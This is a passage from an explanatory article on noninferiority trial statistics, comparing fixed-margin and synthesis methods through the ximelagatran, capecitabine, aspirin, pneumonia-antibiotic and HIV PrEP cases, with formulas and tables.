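But the two trials' results differ by more than chance easily explains (p is about 0.02), so their average is hard to interpret. Desai found it puzzling that the event rate on ximelagatran was about 1.6% in both trials, while the rate on warfarin was nearly twice as high in SPORTIF III (2.3%) as in SPORTIF V (1.2%). When similar trials conflict, Desai favoured the double-blind one. This seems right to me as a general rule, though in both trials a committee that did not know which treatment patients had received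 judged the events, which limits bias.

The rejection had more to do with safety than with the margin. Abnormal liver enzymes were about six times as common on ximelagatran as on warfarin, and Desai counted one well-documented death from liver failure and a probable second among about 3,700 patients. BioCentury's *Exanta strikes out* (2004) reports that the FDA's advisers voted 11 to 1 that the benefits did not outweigh the risks for stroke prevention, and Healio (2004) attributes their decision to safety. On 8 October 2004 AstraZeneca announced that the FDA had found the drug "not approvable", according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *AstraZeneca Exanta "not approvable"*.

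### The same data in one calculation

The two methods use the same five quantities:

- d is the log ratio of events on the new drug to events on the active control, so a positive value means the new drug did worse.
- E is the size of the active control's effect over placebo in the old trials, also as a logarithm.
- a is the standard error of d, and b is the standard error of E. A standard error measures the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.
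- k is the share of the active control's effect that the new drug may lose.

With a fixed margin, the upper bound from the new trial has to be below the permitted share of the cautious estimate from the old trials:

d + 1.96a < k(E − 1.96b)

Moving the terms around turns this into a single test statistic:

(d − kE) ÷ (a + kb) < −1.96

The synthesis method has the same numerator and a different denominator:

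(d − kE) ÷ √(a² + k²b²) < −1.96

For SPORTIF V, d is 0.329 (the logarithm of 1.39) and a is 0.216. The FDA puts E at 1.02 and b at 0.154, and k is one half. The numerator, d − kE, is 0.329 − 0.51 = −0.181. Dividing it by √(0.216² + 0.077²) = 0.229 gives −0.789 for synthesis, and dividing it by 0.216 + 0.077 = 0.293 gives −0.618 for the fixed margin. Both are well above −1.96, so ximelagatran fails by both methods.

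The root of the summed squares is the correct standard error for a combination of two independent estimates. Chance may have made warfarin look too good in the old trials, and it may have made ximelagatran look too good in the new one, but it is unlikely to have done both to the full extent at once. The plain sum allows for both happening in full. It is always larger than the root, and a larger denominator brings the statistic closer to zero, which makes the test harder to pass. The sum is at most 41% larger, when both standard errors contribute equally.

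The FDA's figure of 0.154 does not match its own confidence interval for warfarin, which implies a standard error of about 0.192. The correction hardly affects the test of whether ximelagatran keeps half of warfarin's effect. The more interesting question is whether it has any effect at all, for which k is 1:

| Claim about ximelagatran | Standard error for warfarin's effect | Synthesis | Fixed margin |
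|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps at least half of warfarin's effect | 0.154 | −0.789 | −0.618 |
| Keeps at least half of warfarin's effect | 0.192 | −0.77 | −0.58 |
| Is better than placebo | 0.192 | −2.39 | −1.69 |

The methods disagree in the bottom row, where SPORTIF V shows that ximelagatran prevents strokes if we use synthesis, but doesn't show it if we use the fixed margin. AstraZeneca applied synthesis to the original data from the six warfarin trials and estimated that ximelagatran cut the risk by 50% compared with placebo, with an interval from 17% to 70%.

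If warfarin worked exactly as well in SPORTIF V as in the old trials, AstraZeneca's conclusion was sound and the fixed margin was far too strict. With these standard errors, a useless drug would pass the fixed margin only about 3 times in 1,000, compared with 25 times in 1,000 for synthesis. But the synthesis result stops being significant if warfarin's effect on the log scale was more than about 16% smaller in SPORTIF V than in the old trials. The patients had changed enough to make that conceivable. In SPORTIF V, 81% had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 32% to 55% in the older trials.

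### Capecitabine and the effect of leucovorin

Capecitabine, sold as Xeloda, is a tablet for bowel cancer that has spread. The standard treatment was intravenous 5-fluorouracil (5-FU) plus leucovorin, which strengthens its effect. Researchers measured survival with the hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in two groups die.

No placebo trials of 5-FU with leucovorin were available, so the FDA looked at about 30 studies of adding leucovorin to 5-FU and selected the 10 whose regimen resembled the one in the new trials. Their hazard ratios for 5-FU alone against the combination ranged from 0.78, which favours 5-FU alone, to 1.95. The pooled ratio was 1.264, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.46. M1 is the lower bound, 1.09, and a margin that keeps half the effect is its square root, 1.044.

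The company ran two trials of capecitabine against the combination. The hazard ratio was 1.00 (interval 0.84 to 1.18) in the first and 0.92 (interval 0.78 to 1.09) in the second. Only the second trial ruled out M1, and only barely, since its upper bound works out to 1.089. Neither came close to ruling out 1.044.

The FDA used synthesis to ask how much of the effect capecitabine could have lost. This means setting the test statistic to exactly −1.96 and solving for k. The logarithm of 1.264 is 0.234, and the interval around it implies a standard error of 0.0746. In the first trial d is −0.0036 and a is 0.0868, and k comes out at 0.91:

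(−0.0036 − 0.91 × 0.234) ÷ √(0.0868² + 0.91² × 0.0746²) ≈ −1.96

The second trial, with d at −0.0844 and a at 0.0867, gives 0.41. The FDA reports 90% and 39%, and rounding in the published figures may account for the gap. The fixed-margin formula gives very different answers from the same data:

| Largest loss of effect that the trial could not exclude | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
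| Synthesis, as the FDA reports it | 90% | 39% |
| Synthesis, recomputed | 91% | 41% |
| Fixed margin | 193% | 99% |

A loss of 193% means that capecitabine could have been worse than 5-FU alone. The methods' results differ so much because the old evidence was weak. The cautious estimate of leucovorin's effect, 0.086 on the log scale, is little more than a third of the best estimate, so a fixed margin based on it allows only a very small loss of effect.

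Under the synthesis method, the second trial showed that capecitabine keeps at least half of the effect, but the first did not show this. The FDA relaxed its requirement because there were two trials. That decision can be defended, because pooling the trials and applying the same formula excludes a loss of more than about 38% of the effect, so the evidence as a whole met the 50% standard.

The FDA had other reasons for approval. The 10 old trials measured only what leucovorin adds to 5-FU, and 5-FU probably has some effect of its own, so the full effect of the standard treatment was probably larger than the estimate. Tumours also shrank in significantly more patients on capecitabine. Capecitabine and 5-FU are very similar in structure and action, which makes it less likely that one works and the other doesn't.

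These reasons mattered more than the statistics of either trial alone. By the same synthesis calculation, SPORTIF V ruled out a loss of more than 84% of warfarin's effect, a slightly better result than capecitabine's first trial. But ximelagatran damaged some patients' livers, and because it belonged to a new class of drugs, the FDA could not rely on its similarity to warfarin.

### Which method for which question

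The FDA recommends the fixed margin for two practical reasons. The margin is a single number that doctors can understand, and researchers can calculate it, debate it and use it to set the new trial's size before the trial begins. The method's larger standard error also leaves some room for small departures from constancy. The FDA acknowledges that synthesis is more efficient and that trials using it can be smaller if constancy holds.

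In *The draft FDA guideline on non-inferiority clinical trials*, Huitfeldt and Hummel (2011) argued for synthesis on behalf of Europe's industry statisticians. They held that the error that matters is declaring a useless drug effective, and that synthesis directly controls the probability of that error. They considered M1 only a step in the calculation and thought that testing against it mistook that step for the goal. They also objected to the draft's claim that synthesis has fundamental problems that the fixed margin avoids, because the two methods differ only in how they combine the standard errors. In the final version, the FDA called the interpretation of a noninferiority trial "fundamentally a synthesis" but still preferred the fixed margin.

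The FDA wants companies to use the fixed margin to rule out M1 but lets them use synthesis for M2. This combination can produce odd results. If the hazard ratio in capecitabine's second trial had been 0.93 instead of 0.92, the drug would have passed the synthesis test for keeping half of the effect but failed the fixed-margin test for keeping any of it.

The EMA uses the two methods the other way round. Under its 2025 draft, synthesis may be acceptable for showing that a drug beats placebo, if the company justifies it well. Showing that the loss of effect is clinically acceptable requires a fixed margin, because synthesis specifies a fraction of the effect to keep, not a number of points or patients that doctors could judge. The FDA's M2 is usually a fraction anyway, so switching to synthesis removes little clinical judgment from the FDA's approach.

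The EMA also doubts that the larger standard error gives enough protection. Its size depends on the new trial's precision, which researchers don't know exactly in advance, and not on how much the active control's effect may have changed. The draft therefore recommends requiring the new drug to keep some fraction of the active control's effect whichever method a company uses. For synthesis, it recommends that this fraction be clearly larger than zero.

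### Stating how much the effect may have changed

Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025), in *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives*, put both methods into one formula. In the notation used above, and leaving out a term for other success criteria, it is:

(d − k(1 + λ)E) ÷ √(a² + u²k²(1 + λ)²b²) < −1.96

The new quantity λ is the assumed change in the active control's effect since the old trials, so λ = −0.2 means the effect is now 20% weaker. The other new quantity, u, sets how much the uncertainty of the old estimate counts. Ordinary synthesis has λ = 0 and u = 1, so it assumes the effect has not changed and counts the uncertainty in full. The fixed margin has u = 0 and λ = −1.96b ÷ E, so it treats the old estimate as exact but assumes the active control has since become weaker, by an amount that depends only on the precision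 of the old trials.

That hidden assumption is easy to work out for the drugs so far:

| Active control | Best estimate of effect | Cautious estimate | Assumed weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streptokinase | 2.6 points | 2.1 points | 19% |
| Warfarin | 1.02 (log scale) | 0.64 | 37% |
| 5-FU with leucovorin | 0.234 (log scale) | 0.086 | 63% |

The ranking depends little on how much each effect was likely to have changed. Streptokinase has the smallest allowance because its old trials were large, even though the FDA had a specific reason to expect its absolute effect to shrink, since death rates were falling. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues note more generally that the fixed margin protects least when the old estimate is precise but the new patients differ from the old ones.

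Their alternative is to choose λ openly and keep the old trials' uncertainty in the calculation. They illustrate it with a planned trial of a new HIV prevention drug against injections of cabotegravir, which prevent an estimated 92.8% of infections. The new drug has to keep half of that effect on the log scale, and the trial should have a 90% chance of success if the new drug prevents 95% of infections:

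| Method | Assumed weakening of cabotegravir | Participants | Lowest efficacy of cabotegravir at which false approvals stay within 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | none | 7,208 | 92.8% |
| Synthesis with an assumed weakening | 23% | 10,090 | 86.8% |
| The same, with the old trials' uncertainty at full size | 23% | 12,012 | 84.3% |
| Fixed margin | 45% | 15,516 | 85.9% |

The fixed margin needs the most participants but doesn't give the most protection. The method in the third row tolerates a larger fall in cabotegravir's efficacy with about 3,500 fewer people. That advantage depends on choosing a sensible λ, and the 23% used here is one standard error of the old estimate. It is no more based on changes in patients or care than the figure built into the fixed margin, although it is easier to see and dispute.

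The fraction to keep and the allowance for a weaker control are easy to confuse because k and 1 + λ appear in the formula only as a product. Requiring a drug to keep half of an unchanged effect is therefore the same test as requiring it to beat placebo when the control has lost half of its effect. By synthesis, SPORTIF V can support either of two claims, but not both at once: ximelagatran kept at least 16% of warfarin's effect if that effect was unchanged, or it beat placebo as long as warfarin's effect had shrunk by no more than 16%. If a drug has to keep half of the effect for the patients' sake, and the company also doubts that the old effect still holds, the test needs a further allowance.

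## Aspirin and pneumonia, where the old evidence conflicts or is missing

The fixed-margin and synthesis methods both start by estimating how far the active control beat placebo in older trials. The older trials of aspirin after a heart attack contradict each other, and nobody ever ran a randomised placebo trial of antibiotics for pneumonia. The FDA still accepted a margin for pneumonia, but it concluded that the evidence on aspirin could not support one.

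### Six aspirin trials

By 1993, researchers had compared aspirin with placebo in six large trials of people who had survived a heart attack. The FDA lists the death rates:

| Trial | Published | Patients | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRC-1 | 1974 | 1,239 | 8.0% | 10.7% | 0.74 (0.52 to 1.05) |
| CDP | 1976 | 1,529 | 5.8% | 8.3% | 0.70 (0.48 to 1.01) |
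| MRC-2 | 1979 | 1,682 | 12.2% | 14.8% | 0.83 (0.65 to 1.05) |
| GASP | 1979 | 626 | 10.1% | 12.3% | 0.82 (0.53 to 1.28) |
| PARIS | 1980 | 1,216 | 10.5% | 12.8% | 0.82 (0.59 to 1.13) |
| AMIS | 1980 | 4,524 | 10.9% | 9.7% | 1.12 (0.94 to 1.33) |

Five trials lean towards aspirin, though none shows a significant effect by itself. AMIS, which had more patients than the next three largest trials combined, leans against aspirin. The difference between AMIS and the other five is too large to attribute to chance (p ≤ 0.005).

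The simplest way to pool the six trials is a fixed-effect analysis. It assumes that they all measured the same true effect, which is probably wrong because their results differ so much. The analysis weights each trial in proportion to 1 ÷ s², where s is the trial's standard error, so AMIS gets about 41% of the weight. The pooled relative risk is 0.91, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.02.

A random-effects analysis assumes instead that the true effect varies from trial to trial, and it estimates the average. The weights become 1 ÷ (s² + τ²), where τ is the estimated spread of the true effects. For aspirin, τ works out to about 0.15 on the log scale. AMIS has a standard error of 0.09 and GASP one of 0.22, so AMIS counts more than six times as much as GASP without τ² but only two and a half times as much with it. The share of AMIS falls to about 26%. The relative risk moves to 0.86, which looks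 better for aspirin, while the interval widens to 0.69 to 1.08. (The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give 0.73 to 1.02. The FDA's wider interval fits the multiplier of 2.57 that statisticians can use when they have only six trials.)

M1 comes from the cautious end of that interval, which here is 8% more deaths on aspirin than on placebo. A new drug could match aspirin without preventing any deaths, so there is no margin to set.

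The FDA calls it invalid to leave out AMIS without a clinical or scientific reason, and a disappointing result is not one. Leaving it out would solve the problem numerically, since the other five trials give a pooled estimate of about 0.79, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.91, and M1 becomes 1 ÷ 0.91, or roughly a 9% increase in deaths. The FDA did leave out ISIS-2, which had favoured aspirin, but for a reason that did not depend on its result. That trial gave the drug during the first day of a heart attack and so addressed a different question.

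The distinction is harder to apply when a trial is unusual in both its patients and its result. Fleming describes six small trials of heparin, a drug against clots, in patients with unstable heart disease. One of them accounted for two thirds of all the deaths and heart attacks. In that trial, 29% of patients died or had a heart attack, far more than in the later trial that used heparin as the active control. Excluding it would make the old evidence more relevant but the estimate much less precise. It was also the trial least favourable to heparin, which cut the odds of death or heart attack by about 15% there and by 40% or more in the others for which a figure can be calculated. A sponsor who already knows these results can therefore make a reasonable case for either including or excluding the trial, depending on which helps.

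Aspirin has a better record when repeat heart attacks are counted along with deaths. Two of the six trials, MRC-2 and PARIS, show a significant benefit on this combined outcome, and aspirin's approved use after a heart attack is based on them. AMIS again shows little benefit, with a ratio of 0.97. The random-effects estimate is about 0.8, and the FDA gives its upper bound as approximately 1.0. Recomputing that bound with the method that reproduces the FDA's interval for deaths gives about 0.96. M1 would then be a 4% increase, and half of M1 would be 2%. A trial would need more than 200,000 patients per group to exclude a 2% increase.

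Aspirin therefore has an approved use for which it can't serve as an active control. The FDA says it usually approves a drug on two positive trials and may never have analysed the failed ones, so a drug's label is a poor guide to M1. Beta blockers have a similar record. Only a few of the more than 30 trials that tested them after heart attacks showed a significant improvement in survival or other heart outcomes.

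Antidepressants have the same problem, as do drugs for pain, insomnia and irritable bowel syndrome. More old trials would not help much, because they can give a more precise estimate of a drug's average effect but can't guarantee that it will beat placebo in the next trial. For most of these conditions, a placebo is still acceptable. Companies can also limit the time patients spend on placebo, for instance by giving everyone the drug first, then randomly choosing some of those who respond to it and switching them to placebo until their symptoms return.

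### Antibiotic margins of 10, 15 and 20 points

With antibiotics, the FDA spent years approving drugs by a rule that didn't require any estimate of the active control's effect. In a 1992 document for companies, its anti-infective division tied the margin to the cure rate of whichever drug did better in the trial:

| Cure rate on the better drug | Margin | Patients per group for a 90% chance of passing |
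|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 10 points | 100 (if 95% recover) |
| 80% to 89% | 15 points | 120 (if 85% recover) |
| 70% to 79% | 20 points | 100 (if 75% recover) |

The last column, calculated with the usual sample-size formula for two equally good drugs, suggests that the FDA's rule kept trials at around 100 patients per group by widening the margin as the cure rate fell. Cure rates near 100% vary less by chance, so a small trial can use a narrow margin when nearly all patients recover. With a 10-point margin, a trial in which 75% of patients recover would need almost 400 per group.

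There is a clinical argument for the narrow margin at the highest cure rates. If 95% of patients recover on the old drug, a loss of 10 points triples the number of failures, from 5 in 100 to 15. The 1997 European guideline proposed a margin of 10 points at every cure rate but noted that a smaller one might be needed above 90%.

The American rule had two statistical faults. First, the margin jumped at the edges of the bands. If the confidence interval reached 12 points below the old drug, the new drug failed when the better of the two cured 91% of patients but passed when it cured 89%. Second, the margin depended on the trial's own results, so nobody could set it in advance, which raised the chance of passing an inferior drug.

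The rule's more serious fault was that a cure rate doesn't show how many patients would have recovered without treatment. Suppose that 80% of patients with a sinus infection recover on an antibiotic and 75% recover without one. The rule gives a margin of 15 percentage points, so a new drug that just meets it could have a recovery rate of 65%, which is 10 points lower than with no treatment. Such wide margins also speed up biocreep, the loss of effect over a series of trials in which each slightly worse drug becomes the next comparator. In February 2001 the FDA withdrew the rule and referred companies to E10, which calls for evidence of the active control's effect over placebo.

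The antibiotic telithromycin, sold as Ketek, was under review during this change. Aventis had applied in March 2000 to sell it for pneumonia, sinusitis, tonsillitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis, according to the consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills. The Pharma Letter's *Ketek recommended for approval in USA but with disappointing indications* reports that the FDA's advisers at first backed it only for pneumonia, by 7 votes to 3, and asked for more data on bronchitis and sinusitis. In April 2004 the FDA approved telithromycin, refusing only the use for tonsillitis.

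The evidence for telithromycin came from noninferiority trials. After reports of four deaths and a liver transplant, the FDA added a warning about liver damage and asked its advisers to weigh the drug's benefits again. According to Patient Care, the FDA's Jenkins told them that the trials did not contain enough information to confirm that the drug works for bronchitis or sinusitis. The advisers wanted approval for both uses withdrawn but supported keeping the drug on the market as a second choice for pneumonia. Pharma Intelligence's *Antibiotic Efficacy Rereview Would Be Triggered Only By Safety Issues* reports that the FDA had no plans to seek superiority trials of other antibiotics already on sale unless safety concerns arose.

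The split between pneumonia and the milder infections makes sense. Most sinus infections clear up without treatment, so two drugs with the same cure rate may both be doing nothing. Fleming makes the same point about ear infections, and notes that the ethical objection to a placebo is weakest in these illnesses. But untreated pneumonia is so often fatal that a low death rate on two antibiotics is hard to explain unless both work.

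### Pneumonia deaths from 1929 to 1962

The FDA will accept historical evidence in place of randomised trials under three conditions. Researchers need a good estimate of what happens to untreated patients, and an estimate of the cure rate on the active control, preferably from several settings. The treated and untreated patients must also be comparable.

Even then, the gap between the two rates must be large. If 10% to 20% of patients recover without treatment and 70% to 80% with it, a company may be able to derive a margin. If the rates are 40% and 55%, the FDA would not accept the 15-point difference as the treatment's effect, because a different definition of the disease or better nursing could easily explain it.

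For pneumonia, the FDA compared death rates from before and after the arrival of antibacterial drugs. The first two studies covered patients with and without bacteria in the blood, and the last only patients who had them:

| Untreated patients | Deaths | Treated patients | Deaths | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,832 in 1929–1940 | 41% | 1,220 on sulfonamides, 1939–1941 | 17% | 24 points (21 to 27) |
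| 1,087 in 1939–1940 | 30.5% | 1,274 on sulfonamides, 1938–1950 | 12.3% | 18.2 points (15 to 21) |
| The same 1,087 | 30.5% | 920 on penicillins or tetracyclines, 1938–1950 | 5.1% | 25.4 points (22 to 28) |
| 17 in 1952–1962 | 82% | 437 in 1952–1962 | 17% | 65 points (41 to 79) |

Death rates among treated patients are fairly consistent, from 5% to 17% over three decades. Rates among untreated patients range from 31% to 82%, although the highest figure comes from only 17 people.

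The FDA concedes that it can't calculate M1 from these studies by its usual method. It argues that pneumonia would clearly kill far more people untreated than treated, so a drug that meets a margin of about 10 points would still be better than no treatment. The FDA doesn't use a formula to get the 10 from the table. The lowest bound in the table is 15 points, so on the most cautious reading, a drug that meets the margin keeps at least a third of the effect. For heart drugs, the FDA asks for at least half.

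Ten percentage points is a generous limit for an acceptable loss. If 5% of patients die on penicillin, almost 15% could die on a drug that barely meets the margin. Fleming and Powers (2008), in *Issues in Noninferiority Trials*, point out that doctors would consider a drug that lowered mortality by 10 points an important advance, which makes it hard to call a loss of the same size acceptable.

Fleming and Powers also reviewed the old studies in more detail, and worried most that the treated and untreated patients weren't comparable. Doctors chose whom to treat, or gave the drug to every other patient without concealing whose turn it was, so comparing death rates could be misleading. In one study, 9 of 18 patients on sulfanilamide died, compared with 1 of 18 who received no specific treatment. But all the untreated patients were under 30 and had no bacteria in their blood, while 13 of the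 treated patients were over 30 and 10 had bacteria in their blood.

To reduce this kind of distortion, they took the ten papers that reported deaths by both age and blood infection and compared like with like:

| Patients | Deaths untreated | Deaths treated | Difference (95% interval) | Proposed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in blood, 12–29 years | 64% | 24% | 40 points (20 to 61) | 10 points |
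| Bacteria in blood, 30–49 years | 75% | 28% | 46 points (35 to 57) | 10 points |
| Bacteria in blood, 50 and over | 93% | 48% | 46 points (35 to 57) | 10 points |
| No bacteria in blood, 12–29 years | 9% | 4% | 5 points (0 to 9) | none |
| No bacteria in blood, 30–49 years | 18% | 8% | 10 points (5 to 14) | 2.5 points |
| No bacteria in blood, 50 and over | 49% | 16% | 33 points (26 to 40) | 10 points |

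They capped the margin at 10 points on clinical grounds, and the 2.5 points in the fifth row is half the lower bound. The FDA's single margin of 10 points is defensible for older patients and for anyone with bacteria in the blood. For people in their thirties and forties without bacteria in the blood, it equals the best estimate of the drug's whole effect, and for younger people it is twice the best estimate. A company that enrolled mostly young, mildly ill patients could therefore pass with a drug that doesn't work.

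Better care could cause the same problem. If modern hospitals halved both death rates in the second row of the FDA's table, the effect of the sulfonamides would shrink from 18.2 percentage points to 9.1, which is less than the margin. Fleming and Powers reply that the overall death rate from pneumonia has not changed in 60 years, and that around 30% of seriously ill patients still die with treatment. This is some evidence that the disease remains severe, but it comes from treated patients, and no one knows how many of them would die today without antibiotics.

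### From deaths to symptoms

Most pneumonia trials don't use death as their main outcome, because too few patients die. In an early draft of its pneumonia guidance, the FDA proposed to judge drugs by whether all signs and symptoms had cleared, with a margin of 15 percentage points for intravenous drugs and 10 for those available only as tablets. It justified both margins with the old data on deaths.

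The consumer group Public Citizen accepted that antibiotics reduce deaths from pneumococcal pneumonia by at least 15 to 22 percentage points, but objected that a margin for any other outcome needs evidence of an effect on that outcome. The objection is sound, because a drug that prevents 20 deaths per 100 patients may not relieve coughing in 20 more survivors. When the FDA consulted its advisers again, they proposed a 10-point margin but could not agree on whether the evidence supported any outcome besides death, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *FDA Panel Offers Specifics For Revised CAP Trial Guidance, No Big Changes*.

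The FDA then went back to the 1930s for evidence on recovery. Its current guidance, *Community-Acquired Bacterial Pneumonia* (2020), compares 663 untreated patients in one study with 100 and 30 patients on sulfapyridine in two others. By the fourth day, recovery rates were 72 and 77 percentage points higher with sulfapyridine. Another study included both groups, with 225 patients on sulfapyridine and 472 without specific treatment, and found a difference of about 30 points after two to three days, with an interval from 22 to 37. Some of its untreated patients had mild pneumonia, so it may understate the benefit in serious cases. The differences shrink at later times because the untreated survivors recover too.

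From these figures the FDA takes an M1 of at least 20 points, just under the lowest bound of 22. It considers a margin of 12.5 points reasonable when the outcome is improvement by day 4 in at least two of four symptoms (chest pain, cough, phlegm and difficulty breathing), with none getting worse. If 80% of patients improve on both drugs, a trial with that margin needs about 225 patients per group. A margin of 10 points, half of M1, would require about 350. The agency wants companies to justify the margin they choose and may consider more than 12.5 points in some circumstances. Its listing for the guidance, *Community-Acquired Bacterial Pneumonia* (2014), gives June 2020 as the latest update.

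The old doctors didn't record those four symptoms separately, and mostly judged recovery by a fall in temperature and a general impression that the patient was better. Fleming and Powers had already argued that such records can't support a margin. In one study they cite, the temperature returned to normal within three days in about half of the treated patients and a quarter of the others, but fever often came back, and its average duration in hospital was 4.8 days with the drug and 5.6 without it. The FDA lists the poor definitions as a limitation but argues that the effect is large and appears in every study. That is a fair reason to believe in some early benefit, and the discount from 30 or 70 points to 20 allows for considerable error.

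The discount also has to cover a change in the bacteria. Nearly all the patients in the old studies had pneumococcal pneumonia, but in recent trials, laboratories found pneumococcus in fewer than 20% of patients. Other bacteria cause many of today's cases, and there is little evidence of how much antibiotics help against some of them, such as *Mycoplasma*. Public Citizen told the FDA's advisers in *Issues in Clinical Trials of New Drugs for Community-Acquired Bacterial Pneumonia* that no reliable margin could come from such cases. A standard antibiotic may also do nothing against bacteria that have become resistant to it.

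Suppose antibiotics help 20 in every 100 patients who have a treatable infection and none of the others. If more than 37.5% of the patients in a trial have something else, such as a virus, the control's effect across the trial is smaller than the 12.5-point margin. If antibiotics instead help 30 in every 100 patients with a treatable infection, that threshold rises to about 58%. The real share of patients without a treatable infection is unknown because a negative laboratory test doesn't rule out a bacterial infection.

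In its early draft, the FDA dealt with this by making patients with a confirmed bacterial infection the main group for analysis. The 2020 guidance requires this only for drugs that target a narrow range of bacteria, and trials of other drugs can generally count everyone enrolled. The FDA also lets up to a quarter of the patients receive one dose of another short-acting antibiotic before the trial, although this can make the two drugs look more alike. Excluding those patients would tend to leave out the sickest people, because doctors treat them first, and the remaining patients would be more likely to recover on any drug.

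## HIV prevention drugs and a comparator whose effect changes

In a trial of pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), the use of HIV drugs to prevent infection, the active control's effect depends on how many participants take their pills, just as in a pneumonia trial it depends on how many patients have an infection the drug can treat. The standard PrEP pill combines tenofovir disoproxil fumarate with emtricitabine (TDF/FTC) and prevents more than 95% of infections in people who take it as directed, as Dunn, Stirrup and colleagues note in *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials* (2023). But trials count everyone assigned the pill, including those who don't take it. By that count, TDF/FTC prevented 86% of infections in two trials and only 44% in a third. The number of infections it prevents also depends on how common HIV is locally, because there are few infections to prevent among people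 who would rarely catch HIV without the pill.

### Two margins from the same three trials

The DISCOVER trial compared TDF/FTC with TAF/FTC, a newer pill that contains another form of tenofovir and is gentler on the kidneys and bones. It followed 5,387 men and transgender women who have sex with men, at 94 clinics in Europe and North America. Glidden, Stirrup and Dunn, in *A Bayesian averted infection framework for PrEP trials*, set out the evidence behind its margin. A person-year is one person followed for one year:

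| Trial | Infections on TDF/FTC | Infections without it | Log of the ratio (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipergay | 2 in 220 person-years | 14 in 212 | 2.0 (0.76) |
| PROUD | 3 in 243 person-years | 20 in 222 | 2.0 (0.62) |
| iPrEx, higher-risk participants | 23 in 1,328 person-years | 56 in 1,322 | 0.90 (0.25) |

DISCOVER's planners gave the three trials equal weight. People without the drug had about five times as many infections as people on it, with a confidence interval from 2.64 to 9.84. At the cautious end of that interval, TDF/FTC prevents 62% of infections. To keep half of that effect on the log scale, they took the square root of 2.64, so the infection rate on TAF/FTC could be at most 1.62 times the rate on TDF/FTC.

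HPTN 083, a trial of cabotegravir injections against TDF/FTC, used the same three trials and also required the new drug to keep half of the effect, but its margin was 1.23. Its planners counted all iPrEx participants, among whom the pill had done less well, and gave more weight to the more precise trials. Glidden and colleagues explain the gap by HPTN 083's assumption of lower adherence. Recomputing the margin with each choice separately suggests that the weighting mattered more:

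| iPrEx participants counted | Equal weights | Weights by precision |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk only | 1.62 | about 1.4 |
| All | about 1.5 | 1.23 |

Equal weighting is hard to defend here because it gives Ipergay, which had 16 infections, as much influence as iPrEx, which had 79 even in the smaller group.

*Emtricitabine and tenofovir alafenamide vs emtricitabine and tenofovir disoproxil fumarate* (Mayer, Molina and colleagues, 2020) reports that seven people on TAF/FTC and 15 on TDF/FTC had HIV, which is 0.16 and 0.34 infections per 100 person-years. The rate ratio was 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 1.15, so TAF/FTC met the noninferiority margin of 1.62 and would also have met a margin of 1.23.

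Five of those 22 people had probably caught HIV before the trial began. Without them the ratio is 0.55, with an interval from 0.20 to 1.48, which meets DISCOVER's margin but not HPTN 083's. The planners had expected 144 infections, and with so few, one more on TAF/FTC would have raised the upper bound to 1.65.

Of the 17 people infected during the trial, 15 had little or no drug in their blood at diagnosis. Most of the infections were therefore in people who weren't taking either pill. When Mayer and colleagues also excluded participants with poor adherence, the ratio was 0.40, but the interval ran from 0.08 to 2.06, too wide to meet the margin.

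### How low adherence hides a difference

Suppose that 4 in 100 untreated people catch HIV each year. An old pill prevents 90% of infections in people who take it, and a new pill prevents 45%. Participants who skip their pills face the same risk as untreated people:

| Participants who take their pills | Infections per 100 on the old pill | Infections per 100 on the new pill | Ratio, new to old | Ratio, useless pill to old |
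|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.41 | 1.82 |
| 20% | 3.28 | 3.64 | 1.11 | 1.22 |

With full adherence, the difference between a useless pill and the active control would be obvious. When only 20% of participants take their pills, even a useless pill would meet a noninferiority margin of 1.62 or 1.23 in a large enough trial. A margin of 1.62 rules out a useless drug only if the active control prevents more than 38% of infections in that trial, since 1 − 1 ÷ 1.62 = 0.38.

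By contrast, a low local infection rate produces fewer infections without changing the ratio between the drugs' infection rates. Having fewer infections widens the confidence interval and makes noninferiority harder to show. The FDA considered whether DISCOVER had so few infections because its participants were at little risk. It thought this unlikely, partly because they had high rates of other sexually transmitted infections, including over 20 cases of rectal gonorrhoea per 100 person-years.

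### A margin that moves with adherence

Researchers can measure adherence during a trial by testing blood for the drug. Hanscom, Donnell and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Non-Inferiority Margins under Observable Non-Constancy*, propose to use that measurement to correct the margin:

1. Before the trial, researchers estimate how the active control's effect varied with adherence across the old placebo-controlled trials.
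2. They write into the protocol a formula that turns adherence into a margin.
3. During the trial, they measure adherence in the active control group.
4. At the end, someone who doesn't know which drug did better puts the measured adherence into the formula.
5. The researchers test the trial's confidence interval against the resulting margin.

For the first step, Hanscom and colleagues fitted a line to seven trials of oral PrEP:

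infections on the drug ÷ infections on placebo = exp(0.752 − 0.106 × male − 2.276 × adherence)

Here "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and adherence is the share of participants with detectable drug in their blood. (The working paper labels the ratio the other way up, but its worked figures fit this version.) For men with 60% adherence the formula gives 0.49, so the pill prevents about half of infections. The margins come from the cautious end of the interval around that line:

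| Adherence among men | Infections on placebo relative to the drug, cautious estimate | Margin that keeps half of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.30 | 1.52 |
| 70% | 1.89 | 1.37 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| 40% | below 1 | 1.0 |

A margin of 1.0 means the new drug has to be better than the old one. At 40% adherence, a noninferiority trial no longer makes sense.

The protocol also has to specify what the formula should hold constant. Suppose researchers plan for 80% adherence and find 60%:

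| Rule | Margin | Reduction in infections against placebo that a passing drug must have |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the margin alone | 1.52 | none |
| Keep half of the active control's effect at the measured adherence | 1.23 | 18% |
| Keep the benefit over placebo that the plan required | 0.99 | 34% |

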